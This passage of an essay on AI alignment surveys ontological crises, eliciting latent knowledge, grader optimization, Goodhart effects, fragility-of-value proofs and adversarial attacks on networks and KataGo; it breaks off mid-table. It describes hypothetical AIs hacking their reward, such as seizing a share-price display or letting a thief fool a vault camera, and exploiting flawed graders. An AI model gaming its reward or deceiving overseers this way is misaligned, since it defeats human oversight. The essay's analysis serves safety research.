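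Experiments on free will avoid that problem, because the researchers choose who reads what. In 2008, Kathleen Vohs and Jonathan Schooler gave some students a passage by the biologist Francis Crick arguing that free will is an illusion. These students cheated more on an arithmetic test than students who had read a neutral passage. But when Nicholas Buttrick and colleagues (2020) repeated the study at several sites, they found no such effect. Oliver Genschow and colleagues, including Schooler, later combined the results of 145 such experiments. The texts slightly reduced people's belief in free will, but there was little good evidence that this changed their behavior.

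These results count against the idea that people's morality depends directly on believing in free will. They are weaker evidence about people who become thoroughly convinced that nobody has free will, because a few minutes of reading rarely convinces anyone that completely.

Changing one's mind about personal identity also may or may not change what one cares about. The philosopher Derek Parfit concluded that there is no deep fact about whether a future person is him, and wrote that this made him care less about the rest of his own life and more about other people. Tibetan Buddhist monks learn a related doctrine, that there is no lasting self, partly to lose their fear of death. But in a survey by Shaun Nichols and colleagues (2018), the monks feared death more than any other group did, and were less willing to give up some of their own life so that a stranger could live longer. Either the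 doctrine never reached the part of the mind that fears death, or accepting an idea is a poor way to change what one cares about. Either would help explain why people's values survive so many new theories, but neither involves translating the values into the new theory.

One commenter on Wei Dai's essay suggested that people form their values and their picture of the world together while young, and later add exceptions and special rules instead of rethinking their values. On this view, the next generation builds its values on the newer picture. If so, in some cases where values seem to survive a change, new people have grown up with different ones. Another commenter doubted that adults are so inflexible, since people who move to a new town often come to care about a mostly different circle of people.

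The choice of examples may also make people look better at this than they are. Bayesian Investor's *Ontological Crises* (2018) points out that discussions usually pick cases where it is fairly obvious how people would want to resolve the crisis. It is less obvious in cases such as the pain of a foetus or an insect, where people who agree about the biology can still disagree about what follows from it.

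### Deciding afterwards what the values were

Turner and Pope's essay treats people as coping well when their picture of the world changes. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, objected in the comments that people decide which of their values were the "true" ones after seeing which survived. Before contraception was available, for example, people had a bundle of desires that included both sex and children. Once they could have one without the other, many chose sex and concluded that they had wanted this all along. He thought a survey taken beforehand would have produced mixed answers, and some people still reject the outcome today.

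Armstrong compared this to an AI that runs a company and gets its reward from the share price. While the AI is weak, it can only raise the price by making the company more valuable. Once it is strong enough, it takes over the price display. In both cases, two things that used to go together separate, and the earlier behaviour doesn't reveal which of them mattered. He said people "sorta-kinda" maintain their values and adjust them as they go, with some skill and many failures. He called this *value extrapolation* and wanted to automate it, but doubted that the human version would scale all the way to superintelligence.

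Turner denied that contraception is a kind of wireheading. He argued that the desire for sex and the desire for children came from different rewards, so a couple who use contraception are acting on one desire and not the other. He wanted to learn from the process that produces people's way of coping, not to copy the procedure they use. Armstrong thought the procedure might be more useful. He said that people may have an instinctive grasp of the numbers up to about five, but the method of addition they invented works for numbers of any size. Neither was sure how much they disagreed.

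Contraception is an odd example of an ontological crisis, because it changed what people could do more than what they thought existed. Couples had always known that sex and children were different things. But Armstrong is right that a value's survival is a poor test of whether it was a true value. If people count whatever they still care about as their true values, they can never find that they have lost any. A fairer test would record what people care about, and why, before their picture of the world changes, and then ask them afterward whether they accept the result. The surveys of former believers come closest to this, and they show that people kept some values and dropped others.

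Armstrong also suspected that human values look stable mainly because people can't change themselves very much. In reply, Turner asked whether he would take a pill that made him want something completely different, if he could choose pills that gave him any values he liked and understood what each would do. Presumably he wouldn't, since he would judge the pills by the values he has now. But this protects him only against changes whose results he understands. Somebody who loses her faith over ten years never makes a single choice between known outcomes, and each step can look reasonable to the person she has become by then.

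### Getting a model to report what it knows

In 2021, Christiano's Alignment Research Center described a related problem called *eliciting latent knowledge*. An AI guards a diamond in a vault. One part of it, the *predictor*, takes in the camera feed and a possible sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show. The AI carries out whichever sequence has the best forecast. Most of these sequences are too complicated for people to follow, and one might allow a thief to take the diamond and leave a photograph of it in front of the camera. The predictor may well represent the theft somewhere, because forecasting the video requires information about what is happening in the vault. The designers want to train another part, the *reporter*, to read the predictor's internal state and report whether the diamond is still there.

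The designers could train the reporter on cases where people know the right answer, and hope that it also gives true answers in other cases. But a reporter would do equally well in training if it instead reported what a person watching the video would believe. The two kinds of reporter give different answers only when the video misleads people, which is when the designers most need the truth.

In the discussion under *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome*, Gao called this the "naivest" solution and said it was basically what he was proposing that genes do. In his example, the ten tree pictures are the cases with known answers, and the search picks the neuron that fits them best. That neuron may still respond incorrectly to an eleventh tree. Gao thought nearly all the difficulty of eliciting latent knowledge was in making such a method keep working for a superintelligence.

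He also thought people do something similar on purpose when their beliefs change. They think of cases they are sure about, then look for something in the new picture that fits all of them. For example, a judge who becomes convinced that physics determines everything might still be sure that a man who signed a contract at gunpoint isn't bound by it, and that one who signed after a month's thought is. She can look for a difference between the two men that doesn't depend on free will, such as whether the decision came from his own plans or from somebody else's threat. Sometimes nothing in the new picture fits all the cases, and she has a crisis.

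De Blanc's method therefore relies on the structure of the two models and needs no examples, while Gao's relies on examples. Without them, de Blanc's method can classify a sedated dog as fed. With Gao's method, a single example of a starving dog that doesn't bark would be enough to correct that error, if someone thought to include it.

The right translation between ontologies might emerge from ordinary training. In one discussion, a sceptic compared the problem to the mathematical results showing that no learning method works in every possible world. Those results are true, but machine learning works anyway because the actual world is orderly. Another researcher accepted that ontology identification might turn out the same way, but said that people had seen learning generalize well in many cases and had no comparable record of success in translating between ontologies.

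### Whether a finite set of easy cases can be enough

In 2022, Alex Flint and Robert Miles, two AI safety researchers, argued that no automatic method could solve the problem with a guarantee of safety. Flint's version starts with a set of easy cases that people can label without mistakes. From these, the method has to produce a reporter that meets two conditions:

- **Safety:** it never answers "yes" when the true answer is "no", although it may answer "no" when the truth is "yes".
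- **Generalization:** it answers "yes" in at least one case outside the easy set.

Together, these conditions demand more than they seem to. Because the reporter's "yes" is always correct, the designers can add the new case to the easy set. Then they can train another predictor and reporter on the larger set, which gives them at least one more case. If they can always find a predictor that computes something useful for the next step, they can repeat this until they have covered every case, however bizarre.

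Flint thought this was too optimistic, because how to extend a concept to a bizarre case depends on what the concept is for. At a paragliding event he attended, the organizers divided pilots into licensed and unlicensed. Then a very experienced pilot arrived from abroad without a local licence. The organizers could reasonably have classified him in several ways, and they chose one based on what they wanted the distinction to achieve.

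His other example is a surgical robot that turns a dog into its own mirror image, down to the molecules. Every organ would look healthy, but the dog would starve because it couldn't digest any food on Earth. A mirrored diamond would be as good as before. To distinguish the two cases, a system needs information about what people want from a dog and from a diamond. But the easy set contains only factual questions, such as whether the diamond is in the vault. Flint and Miles couldn't see how a method could learn people's purposes from the answers to those questions. They concluded that it can't, although Flint acknowledged that he had no formal proof.

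Commenters found gaps in the argument. One showed that a process can improve forever without covering every case. For example, a program that learns at each step to ignore one more blank space at the end of a document will handle new documents at every step but never learn to read a different language. Another pointed out that no real reporter is perfectly safe. If each step has a 99.9% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that 1,000 steps are all right is about 37%. Others said that repeating the process adds no information, so any case it covers must already have followed from the original labels. Flint agreed that repetition can't create information, and said this was why he doubted that the two conditions could both hold.

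The commenter who gave the example of the blank spaces also suggested a simpler argument that doesn't rely on repetition. If two concepts agree on every easy case but disagree about one further case, the labels on the easy cases are the same whichever concept people had in mind. A reporter that must never wrongly answer "yes" therefore can't answer "yes" to the further case. This doesn't prove ordinary learning impossible, as Flint worried it would, because ordinary learning doesn't guarantee against errors. A classifier that has seen enough cats and dogs will usually be right about the next one, but it doesn't have to be right about every animal that could exist.

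The argument does show that a guarantee must depend on an assumption about which concepts people might have in mind. A girl who hears her father call three Dalmatians "feps" ignores nearly all possible meanings, and she is usually right because her father would ignore the same ones. Natural abstraction, if true, would give an AI a similar advantage, but neither advantage would make anyone certain about a mirrored dog.

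Another reply is that a reporter could answer "yes" in clear cases, including some that people couldn't have labelled themselves, and "ambiguous" in the rest. An AI that acts only on a "yes" would then keep the diamond safe without anyone having to decide whether a diamond that has been taken apart and reassembled is still the same one. One commenter thought the foreign pilot was a case of this kind. If every licensed pilot in the training data was experienced and every unlicensed one wasn't, a system could detect that the foreign pilot had only one of the two traits and answer "ambiguous".

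Flint answered that a system has to know people's purposes to know when to stop. Moving a dog across the room is also a change that may not be in the training data, and refusing to judge it would be silly. A person who had never heard of mirror-image molecules would have no reason to think mirroring was more dangerous than moving. But the system could be more cautious than necessary, refusing both the mirrored dog and the mirrored diamond, and lose only the occasional harmless plan. Flint's argument is therefore much stronger against a method that must handle every case than against one that may refuse.

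People leave hard cases open too. No court has yet had to decide which of two identical copies of a man owns his house, and ordinary property law works well enough without an answer. People can wait to settle such cases because they come up slowly, if at all. A very capable AI might come up with thousands of unfamiliar plans in a day, and if it refused them all, it would refuse many of the plans people built it to find.

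## Whether a solution must be airtight

An AI that accepts some unfamiliar plans will eventually accept a bad one. Whether people can tolerate that depends on the standard they set. A method succeeds in the *average case* if it does well across the situations it usually encounters, with common ones counting more than rare ones. It succeeds in the *worst case* if it does acceptably in every situation that could arise, as Gao's airtight solution must. A spam filter only has to meet the average-case standard, because its owner can recover the occasional legitimate email from the junk folder.

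The harder an agent searches, the rarer the flaws in its method have to be. Suppose the method misjudges a share $\beta$ of all possible plans, and the agent considers $n$ plans picked at random. The chance that it comes across at least one misjudged plan is

$$1-(1-\beta)^n.$$

A method that is safe in a weak agent can be dangerous in a stronger one, because the stronger agent considers more plans. If the method misjudges one plan in a million, an agent that considers 1,000 plans has a 0.1% chance of meeting a misjudged one, and an agent that considers ten million almost certainly will. If the method rates that plan far too highly, the agent will choose it.

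Flaws turn up much sooner when something is searching for them. In 2023, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program purely to beat KataGo, a Go program much stronger than any human player. The new program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, although amateurs could easily beat the new program. Its best strategy was to get KataGo to build a large ring of stones, which KataGo wrongly rated as safe. Although KataGo was superb on average, it played like a beginner in the worst case. A strong human player learned to use the same strategy without a computer's help.

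Even cryptographers, who always assume that somebody will attack, don't demand perfection. An attacker could guess a 128-bit key, but there are about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$ possibilities, and nobody has the computers to try more than a tiny fraction of them. A cipher is good enough if finding its flaws would take more resources than any attacker has. That is a more realistic standard for an AI's values than having no flaws. But the attacker might be the AI itself, which would get better at finding flaws as it became more capable.

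It also matters whether people can undo a failure. If they can, they can fix each flaw as it appears, and a solution that works on average may be enough. But if a system has a one in 10,000 chance each day of doing something irreversible, it has about a 31% chance of doing so within ten years.

### Caring about hard work and caring about the marks for it

Later in 2022, Turner argued that much of the demand for airtight solutions comes from a design that nobody has to use. In this design, one part of an AI proposes plans and another part, the *grader*, scores them. The AI's only aim is to find the plan with the highest score. Turner calls this *grader optimization*. For example, if the grader estimates how many diamonds a plan would produce, the AI aims for a high estimate and pursues diamonds only as a means to that.

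He illustrates this with a mother whose son has been misbehaving at school. In one version, she makes him care about working hard, and in the other, she makes him care about doing whatever she would rate as working hard. At first, both boys do their homework. Then the second boy works out that his mother has a crush on his gym teacher and unconsciously gives higher ratings to plans that involve the gym, so he studies a little less and spends more time there. If he became superintelligent, he might discover that a certain pattern of scribbles on a blackboard makes his model of his mother return a score of ten million, when a good day's work gets eight or nine. The first boy has no reason to look for such a pattern, because scribbling isn't hard work.

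Turner expected any grader to have flaws like this, even one that only has to check whether somebody petted a dog. He was about 95% confident that nobody would train a grader that is secure against an AI of similar intelligence. So he wanted researchers to stop trying to build better graders and to look for a design that doesn't need them.

Turner's alternative is an AI that has values of its own. If shard theory is right, a person's liking for candy might consist of a few thousand influences on their decisions, such as reaching for candy when they see it, planning to get some when they are hungry, and salivating when they hear the word. They would still like candy if they lost the last of these, or if some of the others became weaker or responded to slightly different things. Replacing their concept of candy with that of a flower would be more serious, since they might start eating flowers.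 But people can differ a lot and still share a value. If one person prefers pink diamonds and another prefers white ones, Turner expects that superintelligent versions of both would make diamonds.

Turner thinks these imperfections are mostly harmless because the person's candy value influences which plans he thinks of and which he drops, whereas a grader optimizer searches for whatever its grader rates highest. The person isn't trying to find the plan that most strongly activates his candy value.

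He also thinks an agent that understands itself will protect its values. He imagines a man who is kind except in one holiday home, where he becomes abusive towards his wife. If the man knows this about himself, he will stay away from the house and try to get rid of the tendency. His kindness fails badly in the worst case, but he can arrange his life to avoid that case. Similarly, an AI that wanted diamonds would avoid imagining in detail a superintelligence designed to manipulate it, because it could predict that doing so wouldn't lead to more diamonds.

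The example also shows that this kind of protection requires a survivable first lapse. The man presumably found out about the house by becoming abusive there. That is a terrible way to learn, but he and his wife both survived. If an AI's first lapse did irreversible damage, the AI would learn too late to prevent it.

Turner accepts that no agent can avoid errors completely. If he is grumpy when he considers one of three research projects, he may wrongly reject it, but he doesn't expect the mistake to be fatal. When an agent picks the highest-rated of many options, its rating of the winner is probably too high, because overrated options are more likely to win. This problem, called the *optimizer's curse*, gets much worse for an agent that compares every possible plan. Turner therefore sketched a program that starts with a plan to do nothing, thinks of five possible changes, adopts the first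 one that it predicts will lead to more diamonds, and repeats this until it can't find an improvement.

Turner suspects that the assumptions meant to simplify Arbital's diamond problem make it impossible to solve, because an agent that never reasons about itself can't avoid fooling itself.

### Replies from Byrnes and Shah

Byrnes thought Turner was really objecting to graders that are simple and never change. A grader could instead store a billion scored examples of plans and rate each new plan by how closely it resembled them. Deleting a few examples would matter as little as removing one of the influences that make up a liking for candy. A grader could also mark a plan down for being underhanded, whatever its results.

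He also argued that Turner had only hidden the conflict. Suppose a programmer builds an AI that values diamonds directly, but its idea of a diamond differs slightly from hers. If it finds an ingenious way to make things that only it counts as diamonds, it does very well by its own standards, but from her point of view it has exploited a flaw, just as an AI with a grader would have done.

After talking to Byrnes, Turner explained that he had no objection to agents that rate plans. Someone who thinks of five ways to spend the day with his brother and picks the one that sounds most fun is not a grader optimizer. He would be one if his only goal in life were to find the plan he would rate most fun. That removes some of the disagreement, but it doesn't answer the point about the programmer.

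Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, made a more general objection. He argued that an AI that achieves difficult things must select its plans very strongly, whatever happens inside it. If the attempt to make it select good plans goes slightly wrong, it will select strongly for something else. The mother who wants her son to value hard work might get a son who values difficulty, takes harder and harder courses and gets worse and worse grades. Similarly, an AI rewarded for making diamonds while it was thinking of them as pretty, transparent rocks could later fill the universe with clear quartz. Shah complained that Turner had described how a flawed grader goes wrong but not how a flawed value does.

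Another participant defended Turner, pointing out that Turner had only discussed how an agent should think, and that how to get it to think that way was a separate question. Shah replied that anyone choosing between the two designs has to consider both questions. He also thought a grader didn't have to be perfect, as long as the AI it was grading couldn't find its errors. For example, the grader might see all the reasoning behind a plan as well as the finished plan.

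Turner's best reply was that much less has to go right when a person rewards an AI during training than when an AI maximizes the score from a grader inside it. The grader must be right about every plan the AI could come up with. The person only has to be right about what the AI actually does, and only until it is smart enough to look after its own values. This weaker requirement can still be hard to meet, because people can be wrong about things that did happen, as they would be if a thief left a photograph in front of the vault camera.

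Turner's and Shah's arguments apply to different kinds of error. Suppose an AI wants diamonds and a dealer sells it fakes. Once it tests them, it will regard the purchase as a mistake and avoid that dealer. Wanting diamonds helps it correct the error, as Turner says. But an AI that has learned to want transparent rocks doesn't regard quartz as a mistake. It will protect its value as carefully as the man protects his kindness, which makes the problem worse for whoever wanted diamonds. Turner has a good argument that an agent can pursue its own values without airtight defences, but it does little to solve the separate problem of giving the agent the values its designer wanted.

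In a later discussion, two people argued about whether ordinary training would teach an AI to look for loopholes. They imagined a diamond-making AI in which one network rates outcomes and another suggests actions. The first person supposed that about once every 100 training steps, the AI finds a fake diamond that fools the rating network, and that trainers need about 50 steps to correct the rating. On this view, the correction fixes that rating but doesn't discourage the habit of trying odd tricks, and each new trick is rewarded until somebody corrects it. The second person replied that this habit would gain nothing overall, while the habit of making real diamonds would keep getting stronger and gradually take over. Which person is right depends on how the particular system learns, and neither had experimental evidence.

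It may also be hard to avoid using a grader entirely. A commenter under *some of my disagreements with list of lethalities* pointed out that an AI can sometimes learn by copying existing behaviour or by playing against itself. When it can do neither, it has to plan using its world model, and it can only plan towards a reward function it has learned. The commenter wasn't convinced that such an AI would be hard to align.

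### What selection does to an imperfect measure

When people select hard for a proxy, it often stops tracking what they want. This is known as *Goodhart's law*. To see when it happens, suppose each option has a true value $V$, and the proxy's score is

$$U = V + X,$$

where $X$ is an error that is independent of $V$. Suppose that $V$ and $X$ both follow a standard normal distribution, the familiar bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. On average, half of an option's score is then true value, so $E[V \mid U] = U/2$. The best of 1,000 options by score has an expected score of about 4.6 and an expected true value of about 2.3. Someone who could see $V$ directly would get about 3.2.

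The result changes if very large errors are more common. The table's right-hand column uses the same true values but draws the errors from a Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom. This distribution looks much like a bell curve in the middle, but about one error in 1,000 is greater than 10, which would practically never happen with normal errors.

| Options to choose from | Expected true value of the winner, normal errors | Expected true value of the winner, heavy-tailed errors |
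|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 0.82 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 0.72 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 0.35 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.44 | 0.03 |

With normally distributed errors, more selection always helps. An option with a very high score probably has a fairly high true value and a fairly large error, because it is much less likely that either is enormous. With heavy-tailed errors, a very high score most likely comes from one enormous error, so it indicates almost nothing about the true value. The highest-scoring of a million options is then hardly better than one picked at random.

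How bad that is depends on what a random option is like. A random option is harmless if the options are things a helpful assistant might plausibly say, but if they are all the physically possible arrangements of the world's atoms, nearly all of them contain no people. The calculation also assumes that errors are unrelated to true value, so the winner never becomes worse than average. In practice they may be related. For example, stealing a diamond and leaving a photograph of it produces a high score because of an error, and it also loses the diamond.

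The argument that human care has room to grow, because the most caring person in 1,000 is only ten bits of selection away, depends on how accurately care can be measured. If care follows a bell curve and the test is perfect, the person selected is 3.2 standard deviations above average. If the test's errors are as large as the differences between people, the person selected is only 2.3 above average. If a few candidates are very good at telling the judges what they want to hear, the errors may be heavy-tailed, and the person selected could be close to average.

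The first ten bits of selection also achieve more per bit than later ones. Picking the most caring of all eight billion people takes about 33 bits, but even with a perfect test, that person would be only about 6.4 standard deviations above average, twice as far as the best of 1,000, who takes about ten bits to pick.

Breeding can go further, because each generation starts where the last one stopped. Researchers at the University of Illinois have bred maize for oil since 1896, and about 100 generations raised its oil content from about 5% to 20%, far beyond anything in the original plants. This supports the idea that a process can improve far more than the existing variation shows. But the researchers measured the oil in a laboratory, and maize can't deceive them about how much it contains.

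Thomas Kwa, Drake Thomas and Adrià Garriga-Alonso studied heavy-tailed errors in language models in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024). Developers often train a model to score well on a reward learned from people's ratings, and penalize it for drifting too far from its original behaviour. They usually measure drift by *KL divergence*, which compares how likely the new and old models are to give each answer. Kwa and colleagues proved that if the reward's errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, weakening the penalty can lead to arbitrarily high true value. If the errors are heavy-tailed, some models get arbitrarily high rewards but are no more useful than the original.

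A model could do this despite the penalty. Suppose that one in a trillion of the original model's answers exploits an error worth a million points. A new model gives such answers one time in 10,000 and otherwise behaves as before. Its average reward rises by about 100 points, but the KL divergence is only about 0.0025 bits, so the penalty is tiny. However, when Kwa and colleagues measured some existing reward models, the results were consistent with light tails.

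Gao has also studied this experimentally. He, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton needed a true value they could measure, so they let one large reward model stand in for human judgement. They trained smaller models to imitate it, then used these as proxies to select a language model's answers. As selection increased, the score from the large model rose at first and later fell. When they picked the best of $n$ answers, its gain was close to

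$$d(\alpha - \beta d),$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants that depend on the proxy. (This $\beta$ has nothing to do with the share of misjudged plans.) The gain peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. Larger proxies and more training data generally improved the result. So a better proxy bought the developers more room to optimize, without having to be airtight.

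### Proofs that value is fragile

Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell (2020) modeled an AI whose goal is a proxy that includes only some of the attributes of the world people care about. Resources are limited in the model, so improving some attributes eventually makes others worse. They proved that, under certain conditions, pursuing any such proxy indefinitely makes people's overall utility arbitrarily low.

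Suppose a hospital divides ten units of money between treatment, $a$, and cleaning, $b$, and the true value to patients of a given split is $\ln a + \ln b$. An AI that maximizes only treatment spending starts with one unit in treatment and nine in cleaning, which gives a value of 2.2. Moving money into treatment raises the value until the two budgets are equal, at 3.2, so the early results would make the AI look successful. Moving more money lowers the value. With 9.99 units in treatment it is −2.3, and it keeps falling without limit as the cleaning budget approaches zero.

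Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also found two ways to do better. The AI's goal can take the whole state of the world into account, for example by discouraging changes to things nobody mentioned, or people can keep updating the goal as they see the results. People usually cope with badly chosen targets in the second way. A hospital manager who noticed the dirt, for example, could add cleaning to the AI's goal. This works only if the manager notices in time and can still change the goal.

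In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) ask what happens when designers can guarantee that the AI's values closely resemble people's. They call the AI's values catastrophic if optimizing for them without limit reduces human value to its lowest possible level, whichever method of optimization the AI uses.

In their simplest case, the world has a finite number of possible states, and the designers guarantee that the AI's values differ from people's on at most a share $\beta$ of them. If people consider no state perfect, catastrophic values can meet this guarantee whenever $\beta$ allows even one difference. Their example is a railway junction with two switches and four states, one of which makes two trains crash. An AI could agree with people about the other three states and rate the crash highest. With 20 switches there are more than a million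 states, and an error about just one of them could still be catastrophic.

The requirement is less strict if people consider some states perfect and their values take at least three levels. Catastrophic values then have to differ from people's in every perfect state and at least one other. If 99 of 1,000 states are perfect, a test that allows fewer than 100 differences, or 10%, can't let a catastrophe through. The more states people consider perfect, the more differences a test can safely allow.

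For worlds that vary continuously, Cross and colleagues prove that no test of this kind is strict enough. However small a rate and size of disagreement the designers allow, an AI could still pass if its values match people's almost everywhere but rank a tiny region around the worst possible state very highly. An AI that optimizes hard enough will end up in that region.

Cross and colleagues also consider an AI that cares about everything people care about but weighs it differently. The philosopher Neth had criticized Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell for ignoring this case. Cross and colleagues show that the damage depends on how people rate the states in which nothing they care about can improve without something else getting worse. If people rate one of these states very low, some AI that cares about all the right things will aim for that state. For example, an AI that runs a restaurant could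 care about both the number of meals and the customers' satisfaction, and still serve as many meals as possible even though they are terrible.

Wrong weights do much less damage when physical limits make a balance efficient. Suppose people's value is $2a+b$ and the AI maximizes $a+2b$. If $a$ and $b$ can add up to at most 1, the AI puts everything into $b$ and people get half of what they could have had. If the limit is instead $a^2+b^2 \le 1$, each further increase in $b$ requires giving up more $a$, so the AI chooses a mixture and people get 80% of the best possible result.

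These theorems show that catastrophic values can pass a test, but not how likely training is to produce them. Cross and colleagues say so, and describe the spike as unnatural. Training seems to favour simple functions, and a function that matches people's values everywhere except at the worst state is not obviously simple. But "maximize the number of meals" is very simple. Proving how likely catastrophic values are would require an assumption about which values training tends to produce, and nobody has established one.

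The theorems also assume unlimited optimization, which an AI could avoid. Cross and colleagues suggest looking at *quantilizers*, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. A quantilizer takes an ordinary source of actions, such as what a person might do, ranks the actions by the proxy and picks at random from the top share $q$. On average, it does at most $1/q$ times as much harm as the ordinary source, however inaccurate the proxy is. If it picks from the top 0.1%, the limit is 1,000 times. A guarantee about the average harm of ordinary behaviour therefore also gives a guarantee about a stronger agent, as long as $q$ isn't too small. Turner objected that nobody knows which source of actions to start with, or how to set $q$ so that the result is both safe and useful.

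### Why simple rules can beat complex ones

Gao called the human solution kludgy and naive. Much research shows that crude methods can be more accurate than sophisticated ones. In *Homo Heuristicus* (2009), Gerd Gigerenzer and Henry Brighton discuss a rule called *take-the-best*. To guess which of two German cities is larger, a person using the rule checks the most reliable clue first, such as whether one of them is the capital. If that doesn't separate the cities, the person checks the next clue, and stops at the first one that does. Researchers compared the rule with multiple regression, which combines all the clues, on 20 problems of this kind. Regression was more accurate on the data used for fitting, with 77% correct against 75%, but take-the-best was more accurate on new data, with 71% against 68%.

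The explanation is that a method's expected squared error on new cases has three parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance} + \text{noise}.$$

*Bias* is how far a method's predictions are from the truth on average, over all the samples it might have learned from. *Variance* is how much its predictions change from one sample to another. *Noise* is the variation in outcomes that no method can predict. A simple rule often has more bias because it ignores relevant information. But it has less to estimate, so it has less variance, and with little data the reduction in variance can matter more than the added bias.

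Investors face the same problem. Under the standard theory, they divide their money among shares using estimates of each share's return and how the shares move together. Victor DeMiguel, Lorenzo Garlappi and Raman Uppal found that none of 14 such methods consistently did better than dividing the money equally. They calculated that the standard method would need about 500 years of data to do better with 50 shares.

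A crude method can work better than any more elaborate one that a person could have learned from the same experience. A child has only one childhood in which to learn who her family are, so a simple rule about who shared her home may serve her better than a complicated theory of kinship. If by "naive" Gao means that evolution missed an obviously better method, the crudeness of human methods is poor evidence for that.

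These comparisons test each method on new cases from the same source as the old ones, and nobody chooses the cases to make it fail. One clue for judging which of two German cities was larger was whether a city had a football team in the top league. When only one of the two had a team, it was the larger city 87% of the time. Since then, a software billionaire has paid for the club of Hoffenheim, a village of about 3,000 people, to rise into the top league. Judged by this clue alone, Hoffenheim is larger than Essen, which has more than half a million people. One such village hardly affects the clue's average accuracy, but someone searching all of Germany for the place the clue overrated most would choose Hoffenheim.

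Gigerenzer and Brighton's result is compatible with the fragility theorems because it concerns a method's typical error, while the theorems concern its error on the option a search picks. Typical error matters more if an AI considers few options, the options come from a familiar source, and the AI's largest errors are rare and modest. Error on the picked option matters more if the AI searches widely or its errors are heavy-tailed. A simple rule has fewer accidental errors for a search to find, but its remaining errors are easier to predict and exploit.

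Most human choices involve only mild selection. Picking the best of five ways to spend a day with your brother takes about 2.3 bits of selection, while picking the best of a million plans takes about 20. People's values usually hold up under the first kind of choice, but this is weak evidence that similar values would hold up under the second. Cases where someone else does the searching are more informative. For example, a casino might test thousands of designs to find the one its customers find hardest to leave.

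## How well human perception and motivation hold up under attack and temptation

A casino looks for human weaknesses by trying things on its customers. Researchers who attack neural networks have a much faster and very effective method. A network that recognised a cat in a photograph may label it a dog after someone makes tiny changes to the pixels, even though the picture looks the same to a person. Researchers call an input designed to cause a mistake an *adversarial example*. People seem to have nothing like this weakness. Human perception could be sturdier, or it could be that nobody has been able to attack it in the same way.

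### Pictures altered to fool networks and people

The usual attack relies on the *gradient*, which shows how the network's output would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker. Anyone with a copy of the network can compute it. As a rough approximation, suppose that changing any one of the picture's $d$ pixel values by one unit moves the network's preference for "dog" over "cat" by $w$, upwards for some values and downwards for others. An attacker who changes every value by $\epsilon$, each in the direction that favours "dog", raises the preference by

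$$\epsilon w d.$$

Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, and typically move the output by only $\epsilon w \sqrt{d}$. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has $d = 150{,}528$ values, so the attacker's changes move the output about 388 times as far as random ones.

Nobody can compute a gradient through a brain. An attacker could try to estimate one by changing an image one value at a time and asking a person what she sees. At two seconds per answer, testing each of about 150,000 values once would take three and a half days without sleep, and her answers would vary from moment to moment by far more than the effect the attacker wanted to measure.

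Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, got around this by attacking networks and then showing the results to people. Changes that fool many networks at once are more likely to fool one the attacker has never seen, so the researchers looked for changes that fooled ten. They also gave each network an extra layer that blurred the picture roughly as the eye does. The changes were visible on a screen (up to 32 brightness levels out of 255 in most tests), but they didn't make anyone who looked properly mistake a cat for a dog.

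The 38 participants saw each picture for about a fifteenth of a second before a series of random patterns replaced it, and then chose between two answers, such as "cat" and "dog". Of the 35 people who saw cats and dogs, 29 were less accurate on the altered pictures than on the originals. The changes might simply have made the pictures harder to recognise, so the researchers also tested pictures with the same changes added upside down. Of the 35 people, 22 did worse when the changes were the right way up. In another test neither answer was correct. For example, the picture might be of an aeroplane, altered so that a neural network would label it a dog. People chose the intended animal more often than chance, though the bias was clear only when they answered quickly.

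The ten networks under attack got every altered picture wrong, and two networks not used to design the changes got between 57% and 89% wrong. The effect on people was much weaker, and mostly went away when they had time to look. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that, with time, the brain may correct the error through its many connections from later stages of vision back to earlier ones. They also suggest that people with unlimited time may be just as easy to fool, but by different changes that an attack on these networks can't find.

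In a 2023 study, Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues showed people pairs of altered pictures with no time limit. For instance, both pictures might show the same vase, one altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". When asked which looked more like a cat, people chose the one altered towards "cat" slightly more often than chance, even when no pixel had changed by more than two levels out of 255. But the question forced a choice, and nobody in the experiment mistook a vase for a cat.

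Guy Gaziv, Michael Lee and James DiCarlo found a much larger effect. They compared ordinary networks with networks trained on adversarial examples to resist them, which also makes a network a better model of human vision. Small changes designed using the ordinary networks hardly affected people. Changes of the same size designed using the resistant networks often made people report the wrong object, and the researchers could choose which one. The study shows that people had seemed harder to fool than they were because attackers had been using a poor model of them. Nobody knows how much stronger attacks would become with even better models. The participants saw each picture only briefly, so the study doesn't show that anyone would be fooled after a long look.

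### A trick that beats Go programs and not people

The researchers who attacked KataGo, the Go program that lost to an opponent amateurs could beat, didn't compute gradients through its network either, but they had two advantages that nobody has when attacking a person. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022), the attacking program could consult KataGo's network as often as it needed, and KataGo didn't learn from its defeats while the attacker practised. Training the attacker took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. Letting KataGo search further before each move helped only a little. It still lost 72% of its games against the attacker when it examined ten million positions per move.

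An earlier attacker beat KataGo's network, which was playing without search, by getting it to pass too soon. This ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. The researchers blocked that trick and repeated the training, and the new attacker found the ring of stones.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) then tested three ways of repairing the weakness. KataGo's developer had already made the first repair by adding hand-made ring positions to its training games. For the second, the researchers put another copy of KataGo through nine rounds in which an attacker looked for a new trick and KataGo learned to resist it. For the third, they built a new Go program on a *transformer*, a kind of network that can relate distant parts of the board more directly, in case the weakness came from the older design. The last column of the table shows how often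 each program, examining 65,536 positions per move, lost to an attacker trained against it.

| Defence | Against attacks it had faced, or the original attack | Against a newly trained attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions | Never lost to the original | Lost 56% |
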